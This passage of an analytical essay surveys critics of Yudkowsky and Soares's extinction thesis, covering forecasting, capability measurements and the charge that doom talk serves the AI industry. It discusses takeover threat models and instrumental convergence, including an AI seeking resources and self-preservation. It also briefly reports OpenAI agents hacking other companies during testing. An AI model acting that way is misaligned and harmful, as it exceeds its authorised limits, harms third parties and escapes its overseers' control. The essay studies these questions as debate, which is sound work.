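In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Samuel writes that she found much of the book "alarmingly compelling". She was also persuaded by people who regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, to which society can adapt with safety research and sensible regulation. She trained in philosophy and can usually compare an argument with its counterargument, but here she struggled to entertain both views together. She compares the experience to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, but never as both at once.

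She took this as a clue that each side was offering a whole worldview: a set of basic assumptions, evidence and ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction, and values that fit together into one story. An outsider can't easily tell whether one part is faulty or whether the story contains a value they would reject, so the whole can look more plausible than it is.

Calling a position a worldview mostly describes it. Samuel applies the label to both camps, so it can't count against only one of them, and a worldview may be true. Her comparison with the drawing is also flawed, because there is no fact about which animal the drawing shows, but if someone builds a superintelligence, people will either survive it or they won't. Her title is harsher than her essay, in which she plainly accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares are making arguments and recommends picking both stories apart to check them.

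Samuel's idea becomes an objection once someone finds the faulty part, and Soares gave her a promising place to look. He dislikes even the word "risk" for what AI poses, because people in a car careening toward a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk" but shout at the driver to stop. The comparison makes sense to someone already convinced that AI is leading to disaster, but for everyone else that is still the question. Values also matter. Yudkowsky told Samuel that he still wants superintelligence eventually, since he sees no other way for humanity to settle other galaxies. A reader without that ambition may think a permanent halt would give up much less.

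A colleague who worked on the essay with Samuel wrote in a Vox newsletter, *the philosophy to shrimp pipeline*, that the best way of seeing AI may be "something else entirely". Similarly, a reviewer who finds extinction unproven can reject Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence without believing that AI will be as manageable as electricity.

### Five premises at 90 percent

An invented example shows how modest doubts add up. Suppose a reader thinks each of the book's five premises is 90 percent likely, and suppose the premises are independent, meaning that whether one is true doesn't affect the probability of the others. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. None of the five reviewers proposed these figures.

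This reader agrees strongly with every step but is still much less certain than the authors. To reach Soares's 95 percent by the same method, the reader would have to be about 99 percent sure of each premise, and to reach Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent, 99.9 percent sure. So a reviewer can find each chapter persuasive and the title too confident without contradiction. Mowshowitz, an ally of the authors, wants to add "probably" to the title, though he finds 98 percent confidence in extinction much less absurd than 2 percent.

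This calculation weakens the case for precaution much less. A 59 percent chance of extinction would be an emergency. Even if the reader thought each premise only 63 percent likely, the result would be 10 percent, the level at which Scher and colleagues argue for a halt. Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure, 2.6 percent, by multiplying the probabilities of five stages of his own. He gave a 90 percent chance that someone eventually builds superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training fails to align them, 30 percent that better methods fail too, 40 percent that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and 80 percent that it can kill or disempower everyone. He calls himself a "rosy optimist" and still considers a risk of that size insane. But he wants much more alignment research and thinks that "just try to ban it" is the wrong strategy. A low estimate therefore doesn't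 settle which policy to choose, because that depends on each precaution's drawbacks and whether it would work.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the premises are independent. If five premises each have a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. It is 90 percent if the premises are always all true or all false together, and 50 percent if no two can be false at once, because the five 10 percent chances of failure then add up. If the premises are independent, it is 59 percent, close to the bottom of the range. The actual premises probably overlap, because a system's capability affects both whether it could defeat humanity and whether people would get a second attempt. Someone who became convinced of premise 4 should therefore usually raise their estimate for premise 5.

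Yudkowsky has long complained about this kind of multiplication. In *the multiple stage fallacy*, he recalls that in August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver multiplied the probabilities of six stages and gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of the Republican nomination, which Trump won. Giving each stage a 52 percent chance, which hardly anyone would call extreme, is enough to produce Silver's figure. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this error, because they hesitate to give any stage the high probability it may deserve. With enough stages, this caution can bring the estimate for almost any outcome close to zero.

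Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the fallacy. He estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed, which is the correct method when stages depend on one another. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can be sound but thinks Bentham's Bulldog still hedged his estimates too much by appealing to general uncertainty about each step. To show how the same habit could produce a high estimate of doom, Harms supposes that humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which gives a 63 percent chance of extinction at some point.

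Any such product of probabilities also covers only one way for things to go wrong. Harms lists others that would add to the total: people could use an obedient superintelligence to build a bioweapon, a single rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if most were safe, or people could gradually lose their influence to AI without any attack. But *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing routes can lead to the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high. If someone guesses 5 percent for each of ten mutually exclusive routes, the total is 50 percent, and it rises with every further route they think of.

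## AI researchers who doubt that superintelligence is near

Leslie and Yglesias, who doubted that superintelligence is close, write about AI from outside the field. Several scientists who study AI share their doubt and have argued for it in detail, including Gary Marcus, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Yann LeCun and Cal Newport. Of these, only Marcus was responding to the book. Narayanan and Kapoor published their case in April 2025, five months before the book came out, and LeCun and Newport have mostly argued with AI companies and their employees. These four dispute the wider idea that AI will soon outgrow human control, so their objections apply to only some of the book's claims.

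### Marcus on the missing route to extinction

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had presented their thesis in a thoughtful and entertaining way, but he called the book deeply flawed and the situation "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". He announced the review in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, where his advice was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He placed himself between the physicist Max Tegmark, who had called it the most important book of the decade, and the New York Times, which had likened it to Scientology.

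Marcus returned to the book a year later. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that machines are not yet superintelligent and are not trying to take over the world. He doesn't expect them to try any time soon, though he thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually.

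Marcus's main objection is that even if a machine is superintelligent, wants to take over and can't be unplugged, someone still has to explain how it would kill every last human. He says the book is the best attempt he has seen, but he finds that part of it weak and unconvincing. He adds that people who predict a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

This is an objection to premise 4, and it would apply even if superintelligence arrived tomorrow. It also exposes a limit of the book's chess comparison. The rules of chess define exactly what losing means, but losing to a superintelligence could mean anything from subordination to extinction. Stockfish therefore supports the claim that humans would lose, but not the claim that they would all die. For the second claim, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the machine wanting the energy and material that humans live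 on, and the dispute is over how much of both it would use up. Even if Marcus's doubt is justified, permanent subordination would be a good enough reason to stop the project.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They argue that it will change the world, but only as fast as people and institutions can adopt it.

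Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish stages that forecasts often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people then adopt the products and adapt their work to them. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan gives language models as an example of the first stage and AI code editors as an example of the second. Adoption begins when individuals use such an editor to make simple apps. Each stage has its own pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators set the speed. A model that reads scans better than a radiologist would still need clinical trials, a regulator's approval and staff who know when to overrule it. They also distrust exam results as a guide to economic effects, because a high score shows that the method has improved but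 not that anyone can use it to do a job.

If this is right, it weakens premise 5. AI systems that enter the world slowly, through institutions that test them, should fail on a small scale first, while people can still correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient, instead of relying entirely on preventing one event.

But slow adoption limits only what people choose to do with AI. A system that acted on its own wouldn't have to wait for hospitals to buy it. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 did so during testing, before any customer had adopted them. So to answer the book, Narayanan and Kapoor also need to show that no AI will become vastly more capable than people with good AI tools.

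They do doubt this, and in a passage that Stephens quotes, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Adam Becker, who reviewed the book for The Atlantic, also finds the concept vague. If it is incoherent, the book's thesis is empty, because there is nothing for anyone to build. That criticism seems too strong for the book's own definition, since researchers can check task by task whether a machine outperforms people. A better version of the complaint is that a machine could outperform people at every task anyone can test and might still lack the power to defeat humanity, because power also depends on money, allies, equipment and luck. On this version the concept makes sense, but premise 4 needs more support.

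The May 2026 LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* suggests that the essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be why some readers like it, but it doesn't rebut the essay's argument.

### LeCun and Newport on language models

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end.

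He supports this with a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Developers train a large language model on roughly 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes, which would take a person thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, so the child has taken in some 115 terabytes by eye, as much data as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

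The calculation shows that the internet's text is a small dataset by the standards of human senses, but not that text lacks what intelligence requires. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier, and children born blind learn to reason with far less visual input. LeCun's conclusion is also narrower than it appears, because developers no longer rely only on training models to imitate text. Recent gains in coding and mathematics have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

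LeCun's evidence about physical skills is harder to answer. In November 2026 Elon Musk took a mathematical proof made with an AI model as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes replies that a 17-year-old brings 17 years of experience to the first lesson and that driverless taxis already carry paying customers.

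The book defines superintelligence by mental tasks, so a machine that can't drive could still qualify. But clumsy robots might delay the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, because a superintelligence might still need people for physical work. Yudkowsky told Senator Bernie Sanders's staff that an AI would not kill people while it still depended on them to run its power stations, according to yomoyomo (2026).

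LeCun also dismisses the risk of extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The data calculation and the driving comparison don't support that much confidence, because they concern only how soon powerful AI will come and by what method.

In September 2026, the computer scientist Newport answered Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Newport argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is possible, it is "many, many key technical innovations away". In Newport's view, making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. The companies hope that their models will find the missing innovations by programming better versions of themselves, but Newport dismisses this as an idea that futurists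 have been selling since the 1960s.

He is still worried about the companies. He compares OpenAI's July experiments to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one wins a navigation contest. He wants someone to intervene before there are more such attacks, though he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

Developers grow modern AI systems and regularly get abilities that nobody could have programmed by hand. Newport's remark that nobody knows how to build superintelligence is therefore weaker evidence than a similar remark about a bridge or an aircraft, which would be decisive. The age of an idea isn't evidence against it. Newport's claim that AI models won't supply the missing innovations is more useful, because researchers can now test it.

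### What a late date would change

Even if the doubters are right and nobody can build a superintelligence before, say, 2060, the book's thesis would be unaffected, because it is about what would happen if someone built one, whenever that might be.

LeCun heard this reply years before the book came out. He had said, as though it were a point of disagreement, that any risk of an AI apocalypse was at least a few decades away. Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, answered that this was probably right, and that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been saying so all along.

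Yudkowsky and Soares predict what superintelligence would do but not when it will come, and they say that being unable to predict the date doesn't make superintelligence distant. Their position is consistent, because the claim that building it would kill everyone doesn't depend on the date. But a reader can accept that claim and still reject the demand for a halt now. A halt has immediate drawbacks, so the demand needs a further reason to think that waiting is dangerous. If superintelligence were 40 years away, governments could study more capable models for ten years and might find a narrower rule that worked.

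Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows where the danger begins. This gives governments a reason to act early as long as there is a real chance that superintelligence comes soon. Timing therefore still matters, but the book's argument requires only a modest probability of an early arrival, not a confident forecast.

Limits on chips would also be harder to enforce after another decade of research, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability needs. But a halt that began decades too early would have to last through all those decades and withstand any secret research done in them. The case for acting early is stronger if superintelligence is close or its date is quite unknown, and much weaker if there are good grounds for thinking it is far off.

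### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers give a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rate each task by how long it takes a skilled person. They estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is called its 50 percent time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task from the set that takes a skilled person five hours. This doesn't mean that the model works for five hours or that it can replace someone for a morning.

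Dan Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 onwards, and every three to four months since 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that this progress quickly overtook her own forecast. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after that model, reached about 12 hours.

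Cotra, who now works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally. The true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, its researchers had often guessed how long these would take a person, and the best models were close to solving the whole set.

METR therefore rebuilt the test and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models do worse where success can't be checked automatically. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of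 the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the shortfall didn't surprise him.

OpenAI's internal records show a similar gap. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
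|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, although a model from February had succeeded about half the time on METR's 12-hour tasks. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that test results overstate usefulness. OpenAI also found that its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

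In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts of imminent superintelligence extrapolate from tests that favour clear-cut tasks, because a computer can mark them, while real work is messy. He looks at the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time, a success rate closer to what an employer would want. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than METR's chart or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, would imply.

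Naam has a strong point about the agents' level of ability but a weaker one about its growth. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That growth is slower than METR's recent trend, but it had not levelled off. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published comparable figures.

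### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The strongest challenge to Newport's dismissal of self-improvement comes from evidence gathered at Anthropic, where METR's researchers spent months with unusual access. They concluded that since October 2025 capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been less than 1.5 times as fast as before.

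Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that time is running out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) He writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation. He also reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

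Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, and that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only with models that Anthropic has not released.

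So Newport can no longer treat AI's help with AI research as just a story. But he can still say that speeding up research under human direction falls short of inventing what a model's makers couldn't. OpenAI also describes people as central to its research.

One result does look like invention. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Dan Williams reports that others have independently verified it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, says that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

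This makes it hard to maintain that such systems only recombine what people already know. However, current methods should do best in mathematics, because a computer can check every attempt, so the same generation of models could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still design useless evaluations.

### A test that depends on its harness

One of Newport's readers objected that models had gone from under 2 percent to completely solving ARC-AGI-3 within 2026. In this test a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, and people can solve them all. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 percent in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). "Completely" needs qualifying, because in September the foundation gave OpenAI's model two scores on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

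The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers between moves. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with memory features that OpenAI had designed. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, while the higher one is relevant to what a company can achieve with its own software around its own model. Either way, the rise within six months was very large, and it went against the idea that these models can handle only what their training data contained. It doesn't show whether they can run a laboratory or choose a good research question.

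### What forecasters expect

Forecasts based on surveys still put artificial general intelligence much later than people close to the companies do. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert sees an 80 percent chance that it will exist before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction. The institute defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is better than nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Superintelligence would have to be more capable still, so it would come at the same time or later.

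By contrast, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, NDTV reports.

The superforecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress before. Dan Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. A scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. This is a reason to lean towards earlier dates, especially as the institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before the summer's and autumn's results. It doesn't justify adopting the earliest dates, because the olympiad question concerned only mathematics, and Kokotajlo later led the work on *AI 2027*, which Naam's figures contradict.

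The slow forecasts don't justify complacency either. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of such an AI by 2050 at 40 percent, half of 80. At those odds, a government that needs years to negotiate a treaty could reasonably start negotiating now, though it might not agree to halt development immediately.

### Which doubts have lasted

Dan Williams, who leans towards scepticism, thinks the best sceptical arguments can show only that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of change, though right about its direction. He rejects confident predictions that deep learning will soon "hit a wall", a phrase from the title of Marcus's 2022 essay in Nautilus. The evidence of 2026 has made those predictions outdated, along with the claim that AI can contribute nothing of substance to building better AI.

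The gap between test results and ordinary work remains, as does the weakness in judgment that METR measured. LeCun's point about physical skills has barely weakened, and slow adoption is still a good reason to expect gradual economic change. Marcus's question about how everyone would die is as open as it was in 2025, because measurements of task length don't address it.

Some of the remaining doubts would be hard to sustain if METR's staff began using evaluations designed by AI models, or if success on companies' real tasks rose as fast as success on tests. Newport would have to abandon his doubts if models found a new method without human direction and their developer published enough for outsiders to confirm it. A robot that learned an unfamiliar household job after a few hours of practice would be strong evidence against LeCun's position.

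Yudkowsky and Soares would lose much of their case for urgency if capabilities levelled off for several years while companies kept spending more on computation, or if research kept stalling wherever it needed human judgment. Neither result would weaken their thesis about what a superintelligence would do. They would change their minds about that only if someone showed that developers can give an AI goals that stay the same as it becomes more capable. METR's time horizons and ARC-AGI-3 don't measure this.

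## The charge that talk of extinction serves the AI industry

Marcus and Newport think that people who warn of extinction overrate what AI companies can build. Other critics add that the exaggeration is good for business, because a product that could end the world sounds extraordinarily powerful. This charge is older than the book. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called the transition to superintelligence perhaps "the most important – and hopeful, and scary – project in human history". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* treats such language as a marketing strategy. It cites the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote in the Los Angeles Times that "AI doomsaying is absolutely everywhere right now" and that this was how OpenAI wanted it.

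The science writer Adam Becker made the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares three days after their book came out. He did so in a review for The Atlantic headlined *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*.

### Becker's review

Becker knew Yudkowsky's ideas well and already disliked them. Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Becker's own book, *More Everything Forever*, opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for a future of perfect health and immortality. Becker found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "tendentious and rambling, simultaneously condescending and shallow". He thought it relied on "flat assertions and shaky analogies" when it needed a scientific case based on evidence.

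According to yomoyomo, Becker objects that "superintelligence" is a vague idea, that Yudkowsky and Soares equate brains with AI too easily and treat language models too much like people, and that they give their imagined machine the appetites of a billionaire.

The complaint about vagueness extends to intelligence itself. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, his notes on a recorded conversation with Becker, Karpf says that Yudkowsky and Soares never define intelligence and just ask readers to trust them. Some claims don't need a definition. Everyone agrees that Stockfish plays better chess than any human, and nobody needed a theory of chess talent to find that out. But chess ability can be measured by who wins, while "intelligence" covers proving theorems, judging people and running a factory. The AI models of 2026 are far better at mathematics than at designing a useful experiment.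 A reader who treats these abilities as one quantity will expect a machine that is brilliant at one task to become brilliant at the rest, but that expectation needs an argument.

The objection about brains weakens the book's case less. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison when they discuss the speed of thought and when they use human evolution to predict how training affects an AI's goals. If brains and neural networks differ greatly, both comparisons are weaker evidence. But we also have less reason to expect a machine very unlike a brain to share human values, so the objection gives little reassurance.

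Becker's most original point builds on an argument by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang that the superintelligence Silicon Valley imagines resembles Silicon Valley's own companies, which pursue monopoly and endless growth. Becker applies this to the book's claim that a superintelligence would seek power and resources and get rid of people to protect itself. He thinks the book is describing capitalism and attributing it to a machine.

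Their argument for the claim, though, depends on the point that more resources help with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, and it doesn't mention greed. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain that the same reasoning covers self-preservation, since a machine that no longer exists can't achieve anything.

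This only partly answers the charge of projection, because the machine's goals might still have a natural stopping point. An AI whose goal is to finish one proof would not need all the energy on Earth. Chiang's comparison helps here, because people who work in companies that never stop growing may overestimate how natural an endless goal is.

Still, where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. The comparison can even make the danger look worse, because the companies Chiang criticises are training these systems. If they really do pursue growth without limit, their machines might learn to do the same.

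Becker concludes that the book is a pessimistic version of a Silicon Valley myth. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes his claim that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. He doesn't accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing this knowingly. He calls them "earnest" and says that, unlike many of the loudest voices on AI, "they are not grifters. They are just wrong." His headline's reference to useful idiots fits this, since the term means people who help a cause without realising it.

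### Bender and Hanna on doomers and boosters

The New York Times reviewed the book alongside *The AI Con*, in which Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, make a broader version of the charge. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna present their book as a study of whose interests AI hype serves. They devote a chapter to "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to bring paradise. In an interview with KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, they called the two groups flip sides of the same coin.

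Both groups believe that AI is, or soon will be, immensely powerful. According to a review in Scroll.in, Bender and Hanna think this matters because a debate about whether a godlike technology will save or kill everyone leaves the companies that make it in control of its development, and makes the quieter harm it already does to people look trivial. Becker takes a similar view in Tech Policy Press' *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, where he agrees with his interviewer that whoever sets the terms of the conversation about the future gains power in the present.

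Bender and Hanna also doubt the sincerity of some doomers: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." They accept that some signatories of public statements on AI risk are genuinely worried, but say that for others the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power". In the passage that Religion News Service quotes, they say, for example, that Altman and Elon Musk want investment in their AI companies and that Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wants funding for his research centre.

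*The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, according to Eye magazine, so Bender and Hanna couldn't have read Yudkowsky and Soares's book when they wrote it. Some of their criticism doesn't fit MIRI well. They say that nearly all doomers consider AI development a net good, but Yudkowsky wants governments to stop current development, although he does want superintelligence eventually. They also ask why people who care about humanity's future aren't working to cut carbon emissions while the industry is in "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy, but MIRI's draft treaty would end that dash.

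In *"The AI Con" Con*, Bentham's Bulldog says that Bender and Hanna's picture of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020 but is now out of date, and that they admit to not using the technology. This matters for the hype charge because, if AI were mostly useless, any talk of its dangers would be advertising for something that doesn't work. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to defend the view that AI is mostly useless. But companies can oversell a powerful product too, so Bender and Hanna could drop that claim and keep the rest of their argument.

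They haven't softened their view of extinction talk. In May 2026, on their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they discussed an event on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had held with Max Tegmark and others. Hanna found it "really disappointing" to see Sanders going deeper into the "doomer space".

The hype charge contains three claims. The first is that people such as Yudkowsky and Soares intend to help the AI industry. The second is that their warnings help the industry whatever they intend. The third is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others.

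### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares intend to help

Becker rejects this claim, and MIRI's proposals make it very hard to believe, because someone who wanted to raise the value of AI companies would be unlikely to ask governments to ban those companies' next large models.

The accusation against Bourgon concerns money for MIRI rather than for the industry. The proposed ban doesn't refute it, because a halt lasting decades would leave plenty of work for people who study alignment or advise governments on enforcement. MIRI could therefore gain from alarm even while the companies lost, but so could any charity that campaigns against a danger. Donations give Bourgon a reason to keep warning people, which is some reason to check what he says, but they aren't evidence that he doesn't believe it. Other critics, such as the philosopher Émile Torres, suspect different hidden motives.

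The suspicion is more plausible for Altman and Musk, since both run companies that build what they warn about. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the word "extinction", but that alone doesn't justify extending the suspicion to them.

### Whether the warnings help anyway

The best evidence for Becker's claim concerns the industry's founders. In a review carried by The Spectator Australia, James Ball writes that Altman has acknowledged Yudkowsky's influence on the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer writes that the warnings of AI's potential power proved "intoxicating" as well as alarming, and gives OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as an example. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, describes Yudkowsky as one of the key figures who gave the industry its intellectual foundations.

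Fiction has had this effect before. In the 1960s, Playboy published an Arthur C. Clarke story in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious and causes human extinction. Religion News Service reports that Tim Berners-Lee later said the story had helped inspire his work on the web.

Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI is a serious point against the wisdom of his early campaigning, but less clearly one against the book. He began as an enthusiast who wanted to build superintelligence himself. According to yomoyomo, he realised in 2001 that such a machine would not automatically be friendly, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be very hard. The young founders who read him in the following years found promise as well as danger in his writing. The 2025 book argues that nobody, however careful, can build superintelligence safely with present methods, which gives an ambitious founder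 much less to act on. By 2025 the companies also already existed and had plenty of money, so a warning could do less to bring the industry about.

The effect of warnings on sales and investment is much harder to establish. The companies' leaders do issue them. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports that in the autumn of 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance "that things go really really badly" at 25 percent while calling himself relatively optimistic. Altman had said in 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay intended as a warning but still optimistic about where AI would lead. That September, the public warnings from Anthropic employees set off what Newport calls a "tsunami of media attention". The heads of the leading companies also endorsed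 slowing down in 2026, while the companies' revenue continued to grow quickly.

That combination looks suspicious. It shows that frightening statements haven't driven customers away, but not that they brought customers in. The models improved greatly over the same period, and a firm can pay for an AI model to write software without having an opinion about extinction. To separate the effect of the statements from the effect of better models, we would have to compare companies that warn of extinction with similar companies that don't.

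Swoboda and colleagues mention that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, dismissed futuristic predictions about AI and wanted full attention on its current problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also criticised the focus on extinction at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. If talk of extinction reliably raised the value of an AI company, it would be odd for Meta and Cohere to argue against it. They may have had other reasons, such as not wanting to make their competitors' models sound more impressive. Even so, AI companies clearly don't all agree that talk of extinction is good marketing, and part of the industry campaigns against the regulation that such warnings encourage.

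Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of existential risk has increased investment. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the worry. They add that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so the group isn't disinterested. Their explanation is plausible, but even if ChatGPT caused most of the boom, frightening talk could have added to it.

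The evidence about customers is mostly anecdotal and mixed. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* says that Anthropic's executives seem to have scared their corporate customers by warning about Mythos, a Claude model that was very good at defeating cybersecurity. Such alarm could reduce sales, but it could also increase them, because a bank that fears an attack by such a model has a reason to want the model for its own defence.

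Russell Johnson, who wrote the Religion News Service article, points to Amazon's Super Bowl advertisement for its AI assistant, Alexa+. In it, the actor Chris Hemsworth worries that Alexa+ will murder him, and viewers watch it do so in several ways. Johnson takes this as a sign that Amazon expects the advertisement to make people want the product more. But the advertisement treats Hemsworth's fears as ridiculous, so Amazon may have been trying to make people laugh at the fear, which would be strange if the fear itself helped sell assistants.

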